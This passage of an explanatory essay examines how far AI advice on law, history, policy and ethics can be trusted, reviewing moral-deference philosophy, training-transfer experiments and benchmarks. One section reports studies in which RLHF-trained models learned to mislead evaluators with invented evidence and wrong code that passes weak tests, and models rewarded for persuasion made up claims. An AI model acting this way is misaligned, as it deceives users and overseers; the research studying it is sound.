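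Pierson pointed out that someone with poor moral judgement will tend to choose advisers who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still discover who gives good directions.

McGrath considers this a difference of degree, because people do get some indirect evidence about morality. Social unrest, for example, may be a sign that a society is unjust. She has also written that someone who has often disagreed with another person and later come round to that person's view may have reason to think the other is right about their current disagreements too. Similarly, Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and McGrath accepts that this counts in favour of their utilitarianism, though a fair comparison would include the records of other schools.

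Both tests treat people's present moral beliefs as the correct answers. The first is also less reliable when the adviser is an AI that may have persuaded the user. A user who comes to agree with an AI after long conversations with it may have learned something, or may just have been swayed by skilful argument. People's ratings of AI moral advice have the same weakness.

Singer proposes identifying moral experts by their qualities instead of their track records. He says an expert reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main ethical theories, is well informed about the facts, and has time to think. McGrath replies that an attentive undergraduate could meet these criteria after one course, and that philosophy professors who easily meet them still disagree with one another. Today's AI models arguably meet most of Singer's criteria. Training in mathematics might improve their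 logical reasoning, but a valid argument from a false moral premise can still lead to a false conclusion.

Developers face the calibration problem too. They can use test scores to tell whether a new model is better at mathematics, but they must rely on somebody's moral judgement to decide whether it is better at moral philosophy. A model's technical ability could therefore improve for years while its philosophical ability did not, and developers would have no agreed score to show them the difference.

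### Deferring on moral questions

The difficulty of finding moral experts doesn't prove that deferring to one would be wrong. McGrath distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. A student who accepts a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst is deferring impurely, because the professor mainly knows more about what each of them did. In her example of pure deference, a man thinks eating meat is fine but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong, although she has no information that he lacks. Someone who asks an assistant whether to support a rent cap may defer in both ways, impurely about the cap's effect on house-building and purely about whether tenants' interests matter more than landlords'. The assistant could have an accuracy record only for the first kind of claim.

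The vegetarian seems odd in a way that a driver who trusts his wife's sense of direction does not. David Enoch, who defends moral deference, calls such cases "fishy". If moral questions have correct answers, as McGrath believes, some people should be better than others at finding them, so the oddness needs explaining. She set out this problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) and called it formidable. She thinks moral deference can in principle give people knowledge and justified beliefs, just as deference to a physicist can.

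Another explanation, from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, is that people find moral deference suspicious because moral advisers usually seem to be peers, meaning people no better placed to answer the question. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to ask the other about the weather. On this account, deferring to an AI about values would make sense only if it had better moral judgement than the user, and its knowledge of facts and code doesn't establish that.

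People don't necessarily have better reason to trust themselves. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) takes McGrath's arguments to imply that people can't regard their own judgement on controversial moral questions as more credible than their opponents'. Sherman challenges those arguments, but if nobody can score moral judgements, a user who rejects an assistant's moral view has no score showing that her own is better.

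A person who takes correct moral advice may still not understand why it is correct. The vegetarian can report that eating meat is wrong, but he can't explain why. If someone offers him oysters, he may have to ask his wife again because he doesn't know whether the reason applies to them.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange argues that some AI systems are artificial epistemic authorities because they have demonstrated their reliability and know better than their users. He then examines the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. On this view, if the shop owner had a letter from the supplier waiving the penalty, she should set it aside once the assistant told her the clause was enforceable. Lange finds that the standard objections to such deference, for example that it makes people uncritical, are stronger for AI because its workings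 are opaque. He prefers to treat the output as part of a user's total evidence, so the letter would still count. If authority depends on demonstrated reliability, an assistant can be an authority on programs without being one on contracts.

Other philosophers disagree about whether the term fits AI. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, lists Hauswald among those who revise existing concepts to suit AI. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which today's systems probably lack. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that a system that can't take responsibility or be accountable can't be an epistemic authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2023), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems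 lack however accurate their predictions. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's summary of the published version, *New Publication*, adds that AI can have weak authority in certain contexts.

These objections don't settle how often an answer is right. People have good reason to believe an accurate thermometer, even though it can't take responsibility for its readings either. Accountability matters more when someone is deciding whether to rely on an answer, because a client can often sue a negligent lawyer. So the shop owner may reasonably prefer a lawyer's advice even if she thinks the assistant is just as accurate.

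### Building a record from the parts people can check

Most questions in law, history and policy have parts that people can check, such as whether a cited case exists, when a government ordered mobilisation or how many houses a city built. Each check adds to the assistant's record in that field, so a user who needs legal advice doesn't have to judge it by the assistant's success with code.

Suppose a legal answer is right only if its citations are accurate and its reasoning from them is sound. Then

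$$P(\text{answer right})=P(\text{citations right})\times P(\text{reasoning right}\mid\text{citations right})$$

If 98% of answers have accurate citations and the reasoning is sound in 70% of those, about 69% of the answers are right. The citation record sets only an upper limit on the share of answers that are right. If a fifth contain a false citation, at most 80% can be right, but a model with a perfect citation record can still reason badly. A model that cites cases accurately may also reason about them better, though how strongly the record supports this depends on the correlation between the two abilities. The record also has to be fairly long, because after 20 checks without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

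Developers can also make accurate citations a weaker sign of good reasoning. A tool that looks up every case before the assistant answers would remove most invented citations without improving the assistant's legal reasoning. Because citations are easy to check, they are also easy to train on, so they may improve faster than the rest of the answer.

A record of this kind also doesn't show what an answer leaves out. An assistant may cite only genuine cases but omit a later case that overruled them. In history, much of the skill is in weighing sources. Ballantyne describes a study in which Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students the same conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. The historians did better because they considered each witness's perspective and intentions, while the students relied on their own experiences. Someone who checked only names and dates could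 have missed that difference.

For a value judgement, the record can cover only the factual parts, such as how many tenants a rent cap kept in their homes.

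## Training experiments on whether skill carries over from mathematics and code

Models' scores in different fields may rise together because they depend on one shared ability, or because developers work on each field separately. Researchers can help determine which by training a model only on mathematics and comparing its scores in other fields before and after.

### Training on mathematics alone

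Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 openly published models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved to match in other fields. To measure this, they defined a Transferability Index:

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R_g=\frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b\in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{after}}-R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}$$

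R is the score on test b, and B_g is a group of tests. The second formula expresses each gain as a fraction of the starting score and averages these fractions over the group. An index of 50 means the relative gain outside mathematics was half the relative gain in mathematics, and a negative index means training made the model worse outside mathematics. The researchers calculated one index for other reasoning tasks, such as science and code, and another for tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

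The models differed in size, design and data, but the training method predicted transfer best. Some developers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. Others used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own correct solutions. The RL models had consistently higher transfer indices, and the SFT models often had negative ones on tasks that need little reasoning.

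To rule out the other differences, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of mathematics problems. For SFT they used a larger model's solutions, keeping only those with the right final answer. For RL they used only the answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
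| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

RL on mathematics raised every score in the table, while SFT lowered four of them. RL added 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but fewer than 3 in medicine, the closest of these subjects to the professional advice a layperson might want.

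The raw scores are a better guide than the index, which hides this variation. The RL model's index for other reasoning tasks was 79.6, but most of that comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that the relative gain was more than fivefold. Without ACPBench, the index is about 15. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, got an index of 741.5, mainly because the formula divides by the improvement in mathematics, which was small for this model.

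### RL's advantage over imitation

Later work has challenged the idea that skills learned through RL carry over to other tasks and those learned through SFT don't. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the usual comparison gives RL more data. In their RL set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with both methods and tested it on twelve general tasks. SFT did worse than RL on these tasks when it had one solution per problem. When it had about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of RL attempts, SFT did about as well as RL, even though some 98,000 of the solutions had wrong answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions can still contain useful steps, and that larger datasets include more of the rarer solution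 methods.

SFT on carefully chosen solutions even outperformed RL. But 90% of the solutions in the best mixture came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that developers could do without RL.

Other researchers also find that transfer depends on more than the training method. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) concludes that transfer from SFT depends on the data, the optimisation and the model's existing ability. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, whereas SFT strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions. A model trained by SFT is therefore more likely to lose other skills. However, one SFT model in that paper beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond.

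SFT may do more damage because it changes the model more. When Huan and colleagues asked their models for a resignation email, only 14 words or word fragments in the RL model's response were ranked differently than in the original model. In the SFT model's response, 158 were, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" that carried over from solving equations and didn't help with the email. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL preserved more of the original model's internal circuits and earlier skills than SFT did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's.

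### New skill or a readable answer

Whether training on mathematics improves legal answers at all matters more to the shop owner than the dispute over methods. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, RL on mathematics raised the average score on the twelve general tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Three tasks account for about 8 of those 10 points, including the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, where the score rose from 9.2 to 45.7.

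Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, tested the same untrained model on a sample of MMLU-Pro and got 45.3. The model's knowledge can't explain a 36-point difference between two tests of the same model. More likely, the scoring program that gave it 9.2 could not find an answer in most of its responses, and much of the later gain came from learning to state answers in the expected form rather than from better reasoning. The jump on ACPBench may have the same cause, since SFT and RL produced it about equally.

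Some of the transfer is probably real. Yu and colleagues also tested SimpleRL-Zoo, a version of this model that other researchers had trained on mathematics. It scored 54.1 on MMLU-Pro, about 9 points above the untrained model, and averaged 52.6 on four general tests, compared with the untrained model's 44.9. Those tests lean towards science, where calculation helps.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 RL-trained models with their starting versions on 16 tests. It reduced the formatting problem by using models whose starting versions could already follow basic instructions. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on knowledge-intensive tests, which included law, medicine and finance. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the reasoning each field needs. Mathematics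 and code proceed by fixed logical steps, whereas a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence.

They then trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive subjects also got worse at those tests, though it improved at mathematics. This makes it harder to blame the losses on mathematics training, because more relevant training did not prevent them either.

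The legal scores are also weak evidence. One starting model scored 6.4% on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, and 3.3% on PubMedQA, where each answer is yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher on PubMedQA, so the scoring program may again have failed to read the answers. Such figures could hide a real improvement or decline in legal reasoning.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise reports that RL on mathematics does less harm than SFT in other areas but brings only limited gains there. Overall, the experiments support some transfer from mathematics to code and science but give little reason to expect much in law or medicine, at least for the small models that researchers can afford to train.

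Little skill may carry over from mathematics and code because RLVR teaches the model less than the headline scores suggest. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that published comparisons often allow the trained model more attempts per question than the original. With equal attempts, the original can narrow or close the gap, which would mean that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They also warn that models may have seen some test questions during earlier training. But they treat the question as open, because they cite studies in which longer or more carefully designed RL produced solutions that the original model did not reach.

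### Rewards for fields without a checker

Instead of relying on skill to carry over from mathematics, developers can train models directly on other subjects if they find a substitute for the program that checks answers. Yu and colleagues use the model's own probabilities as the substitute in a method called RLPR. The method still needs a reference answer to each question, but it doesn't need a program to decide whether the model's answer means the same thing as the reference.

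The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The training program then removes the answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and records the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the reference. It does the same with the reasoning left out. The reward is the difference between the two averages, with negative values set to zero:

$$\hat r=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p'_i\Big)$$

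Here n is the number of tokens in the reference, p_i is the probability of token i after the reasoning, and p′_i is its probability without it. Suppose a lawyer's reference answer is that the contract clause is unenforceable. If the model gives this answer an average probability of 0.4 without reasoning and 0.7 with it, the reasoning scores 0.3. Subtracting the probability without reasoning keeps the model from getting credit for an answer that was already obvious.

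Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because multiplying them would make the reward depend too much on a single unlikely word. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the cube root, would rise from 0.18 to 0.32, even though the first token's low probability might only mean that the model preferred a synonym. The method also drops questions on which the model's attempts all earn similar rewards, since these are usually too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

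Training with RLPR on non-mathematical questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the four general tests from 44.9 to 56.1. RLVR with rule-based checking reached 54.7, and a method with a separately trained verifier model reached 54.8. In two other model families, RLPR beat RLVR by 1.4 and 4.1 points. Most of the gain therefore came from RL, and RLPR's new reward added a little more.

The reward measures agreement with the reference, not whether the reference is right. If two lawyers could defend opposite conclusions about the clause, sound reasoning towards the one that differs from the reference may get no reward. Bad reasoning can get a high reward if it happens to make the reference's wording more likely. For a value judgement, such as whether tenants' interests matter more than landlords', whoever writes the reference decides which view to reward.

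Rubrics offer a way to train without a single reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular question, and a grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria a response meets. A simple reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Each c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. For the contract question, a rubric might give 4 points for stating the clause's effect correctly, 3 for comparing the penalty with the supplier's likely loss, 2 for asking which country's law applies and 1 for plain language. A response that meets all but the second criterion earns 0.7. The model then trains on this reward as it would on a reward from a checker. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that RLVR is the special case whose only criterion is whether the answer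 matches the known one.

Rubrics can also help where a checker exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers. It also reports an experiment in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

A rubric gives no credit for anything its writer left out. If no criterion mentions a recent judgment that overturned the usual rule, a response that ignores the judgment can still score full marks. The grader can also be wrong. Tu and colleagues note that people can manipulate AI graders, and that changes as small as the order of the options can shift results by as much as the improvements researchers report. Applying the first criterion in the contract example also requires already knowing the clause's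 effect.

### Questions the model should decline

When an assistant says it doesn't know, the shop owner has a reason to call a lawyer. Ordinary RLVR doesn't encourage this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so guessing never scores lower on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score higher on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

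*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested the effect on four small models. An AI model made competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. With the starting number deleted, the problem has many possible answers. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there had been 18 numbers and confidently gave one answer.

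After ordinary training on mathematics, the models declined to answer at most 16% of unanswerable questions, and usually closer to 1%, although they were instructed to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. These questions included factual ones, such as where all aliens live, so the models also tended to answer unanswerable questions outside mathematics.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In three of the four models, the refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions rose from under 10% to between 70% and 99%. The fourth model, a much smaller one, improved far less. Accuracy on answerable mathematics mostly fell by a few points, and by 10 at most. The comparison doesn't include answerable factual questions, so it can't rule out that some of these models became too ready to decline. But it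 shows that developers can reduce the problem by changing the reward.

RL may not be the main cause of the lost refusals, because SFT alone had nearly the same effect in tests by Tu and colleagues. They gave models factual questions and recorded how many each left unanswered. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version trained by SFT on the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, left 102, and an RL-trained version left 103. On the questions all three attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5% with SFT and 10.0% with RL, while calibration error rose from 0.60 to 0.69 with SFT and 0.68 with RL.

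In the same comparison, one large model trained with RL was better calibrated than its predecessor. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. On the questions both attempted, R1 had higher accuracy (34.6% vs. 27.5%) and lower calibration error (0.32 vs. 0.50). R1's training also included other steps, so RL may not account for all of the improvement. Still, training a model to reason doesn't have to make it overconfident, and Tu and colleagues call these side effects avoidable and not unique to RLVR.

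An error of 0.32 is still large. R1's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 32 percentage points on average, so a user couldn't have taken the stated figure at face value.

### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF, which rewards the answers people are likely to prefer, teaches a model to seem correct without being correct. They paid people to judge the model's answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They were shown the model's argument for one of the answers. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could write their own tests.

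RLHF raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

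In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest available tests, instead of using a model of human preferences. This was meant to imitate a person who checks only simple cases. The automatic check was therefore weak, and the shop owner's test of her invoicing program, a single run on this month's orders, is not much stronger.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on these results. They reviewed the code and found what they call major bugs, which made the set-up unrealistic and let the models easily earn rewards without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but the rise from 41% to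 65% can no longer be used to estimate the effect of ordinary RLHF.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) explicitly rewarded two small models for changing a listener's belief, whether or not their claims were true. With a stubborn listener, the smaller model's average effect on belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also invented more claims about houses and nutrition, which were outside the training setting.

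The listeners appear to have been AI models with set personalities, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would believe the made-up claims. Developers also don't have to use such a reward. Even so, a habit of making things up carried over to new subjects, while the gains from mathematics often did not carry over to law or medicine. An assistant's legal answers could therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

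### What the answer keys leave out

These experiments, like the correlations between published scores, cover only tasks that somebody can score, so they can't measure whether skill in mathematics carries over to advice that has no answer key.

The resignation email shows how little such a score may cover. The prompt also required a title in double angular brackets. A program can count the brackets, but it can't tell whether the letter is tactful or whether the writer should resign before finding another job. RL could make the model's advice on that question better or worse without changing its score for following instructions.

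A panel of lawyers could compare the advice a model gives on the shop owner's contract before and after training on mathematics. For questions of value, a panel's higher ratings might only mean that training had made the model more persuasive.

Most of the controlled experiments use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Companies train their leading assistants on mixtures of mathematics, code, rubrics and human preferences, and rarely publish the proportions. Outsiders can test how well such an assistant answers legal questions, but can't tell how much of that ability came from its training in mathematics.

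## Tests of AI systems in history, law, policy and ethics

Researchers have directly tested how reliable AI models are in history, law, news and ethics. Some of this work is too new to appear in surveys. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), published in June, reports that nobody has systematically evaluated dedicated reasoning models in history or archaeology. But two months earlier, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had compared 18 models, including several reasoning models, on Chinese history.

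Most tests cover questions that experts can agree on, and scores depend heavily on how specialised the questions are and who marks the answers.

### Recalling historical facts

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024), presents a multiple-choice test made from the Seshat databank, a structured record of more than 600 past societies. Each question named a society, a period and a feature such as writing. The answer choices were present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence. A model could therefore be right that a society had writing and still lose the point by confusing "present" with "inferred present".

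Research assistants compiled the answer key from published scholarship under the supervision of established academics. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, and past experience suggested that review would change fewer than 5% of the rest.

GPT-4 Turbo did best of the seven models, scoring 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The same model had scored 95.8% on a test of high-school world history. Someone who tried it only on school-level questions would have had no sign of how often it was wrong about the details that specialists record.

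GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, so its 46% score doesn't show how well current models would do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a database page on the benchmark, lists results for seven models and marks as unknown whether models now score near the maximum.

Newer models are close to perfect on school-level history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The state examination board wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and an experienced examiner cross-checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the pupils averaged 44.1%. The models may have seen the exams in training, since the official answers are online, but they lost marks on questions about communist-era Poland that they should have got right if they had memorised the answers.

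### Explaining the past

Historians also have to judge where a document comes from and what it can prove. In one exam question, models were given three extracts and had to identify which document was written first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer overall, got it wrong in all three attempts. Several models could name the documents but not put them in order. On a similar question, most models compared the documents' descriptions of the world and ignored when and why their authors wrote them.

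The essays come closest to explaining causes, but the marking scheme hardly tested the argument. Some topics required pupils to argue against a given claim, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong side still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marks reward fluent writing more than historical thinking. A reader impressed by the same fluency could accept a well-written case for the wrong conclusion.

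Gao and colleagues set much harder questions. Historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examination and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers. On three tasks (explaining terms, presenting facts and reasoning from evidence), Qwen3-235B did best with 28 points out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 27. Turning on step-by-step reasoning changed Gemini 3 Pro's score by no more than a tenth of a point but raised GPT-5.2's from 11 to 14.

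Each question had about 27 criteria, so a short, correct answer could miss most of them, and a score of 28 doesn't mean that 72% of what the model wrote was false. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning, but on terms and facts they were far behind historians with access to reference works.

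This goes against the common idea that AI models get facts right and go wrong only in interpreting them. The Polish exam fits that idea better, probably because many textbooks cover school facts, while only a few specialist books describe how an imperial exam hall worked. A user who checks an assistant's dates for a famous war may learn little about how accurate its dates are for an obscure one.

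The reasoning scores also deserve some caution because an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, assigned them. Its marks correlated at 0.77 with historians' marks in a trial, and it graded its own answers as well as those of the other models.

No model met more than 23% of the criteria for reconciling conflicting accounts, and most met between 2% and 12%. But only 97 of the 10,891 criteria covered this skill, so even a large improvement in it would barely change a model's overall score. Gao and colleagues also dropped questions so contested that historians couldn't set stable marking criteria. This makes the scores more dependable, but it excludes the kind of question where users most need to know whether to trust the assistant.

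Historians disagree about figures as well as causes. Hauser and colleagues note that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million. A test can check whether an assistant reports that range. If the assistant defends a single figure, historians can judge its argument but can't check the figure, because the true population is unknown.

Some tests use original sources, which may be in poor condition or in a language few people read. HistBench includes manuscripts and images and spans 29 ancient and modern languages. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o scored 18.6% on HistBench with online search, and 28.5% as part of a system with tools for reading documents, translating and searching archives. GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison suggests that an assistant's reliability on such questions depends on its tools as well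 as its model.

### Legal citations, exams and advice

Citations are the easiest part of a legal answer to check, because a user can look up whether a cited case exists. In 2023, some providers of legal research tools claimed to have eliminated hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact). LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested these claims on LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that favored or hurt the tools.

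Both companies have had two years to improve their products, so these rates may be out of date. But they show why a provider's promise is weak evidence, even about something as easy to check as a citation.

Exams test more of a lawyer's work. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) combines 6,218 multiple-choice questions from Indian legal exams with written papers from the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court. For each written paper, certified advocates marked one answer by a person and one by a model without knowing which was which, so their opinions of AI could not affect the result. But exam papers supply a tidy set of facts, so they don't test whether a model can work with the less orderly accounts that clients usually give.

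*LexRubric* (2026) tested models on open-ended legal tasks in Chinese, using criteria such as legal accuracy, reasoning and completeness. Most of the strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on consultations, where they had to work out what the client wanted, organise the facts and give advice the client could act on. The top three models were too close to rank. LegalOne-8B, the best of the models built for law, scored 65% and beat several general-purpose models.

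*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several well-known legal benchmarks. Their questions contain facts that someone with legal training has already selected and arranged. A lawyer who uses AI does this work herself, so the scores may be a reasonable guide for her. People without a lawyer must do it alone, and nobody has shown how well the scores predict the quality of the help they get.

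The shop owner from the earlier examples is in this position. She might paste in the penalty clause and leave out an email in which the supplier agreed to waive it, because she doesn't know the email matters. The assistant could then reason correctly about the clause and still give her bad advice. A benchmark that supplies the email can't detect this failure, and neither can a lawyer who marks the answer without seeing her inbox.

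Lawyers have no single agreed way of marking open-ended work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that early legal benchmarks compared answers with fixed labels and that newer ones rely more on expert assessment, with no settled standard for choosing a method. Experts can mark a document against a list of criteria or choose the better of two documents, and *JudgmentBench* collects both kinds of judgement on the same legal work. The two methods can give different results, for example when one memo meets more criteria but its most important advice doesn't appear until the last page.

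### News, forecasts and policy

Someone deciding whether to support a rent cap needs to know what has happened, what the cap would do and whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. Researchers can test what an AI assistant says about recent events fairly directly. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages on their accuracy, quotations and sources, and on whether they separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

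DW, one of the broadcasters, reports in its summary *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. An answer with no false statement could still count toward this figure if it had a poor source or left out necessary context.

The judges' employers also have an interest in the result, since people who get their news from an assistant may stop visiting the broadcasters' own sites. EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The journalists may still have judged fairly, but a repeat by people with no stake in the outcome would be stronger evidence. The study is also a year old, and companies keep changing their assistants. Its figures will stay current only if the study is repeated regularly, which the EBU was seeking ways to do.

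Forecasts have an answer key that arrives later. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here n is the number of forecasts, p_i is the stated probability of event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An assistant that gives an 80% chance that a city will build fewer houses next year scores 0.04 if this happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so an assistant has to average less than that to show any skill.

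One forecast is very little evidence of a model's accuracy, so researchers need to score many. This is practical for forecasts of next month's inflation but not for forecasts of a rent cap's effects over five years, because the developer would have replaced the model by the time anyone could score them. Testing a model on past events is faster, but its training data may include the outcomes.

Users therefore face another problem of transfer even when an AI system has a good record on monthly forecasts, because skill at predicting next month's inflation may not extend to predicting a housing market five years from now.

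Summaries of research are easier to check. If the assistant cites ten studies on rent caps, an expert can confirm that they exist, compare their results with the summary and look for important studies the summary left out. But competent economists may disagree about how much a study of one city can show about another, because that requires judgement.

### Moral answers without an answer key

Researchers can't mark a moral verdict as right without taking a side, so they measure other things, such as whether a model gives the same verdict when they reword the question without changing the situation.

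van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had an AI model rewrite the posts and asked four others who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is close to how often the models contradicted themselves when they saw the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, although two reviewers who checked a sample of the rewritten posts found that the underlying conflict was the same in all of them.

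Verdicts also depended on how researchers asked for them. In a balanced sample of 1,200 cases, prompts that differed only in how they arranged the instructions led to the same verdict 67.6% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Inconsistency limits accuracy. Suppose each conflict has one right verdict. If a model gives different verdicts on two versions of the same story, at most one of them can be right. If this happens for a share f of the stories, accuracy over both versions is at most 1 − f/2. With f at 24.3%, no more than about 88% of the verdicts could be right. Perfect consistency removes this limit but is not evidence of accuracy, because a model that blamed the narrator every time would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

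Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model gave the same verdict for both wordings in at least 9 of 10 pairs of reworded questions. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and Madur, an independent researcher, wrote all the scenarios without having a panel of ethicists check them.

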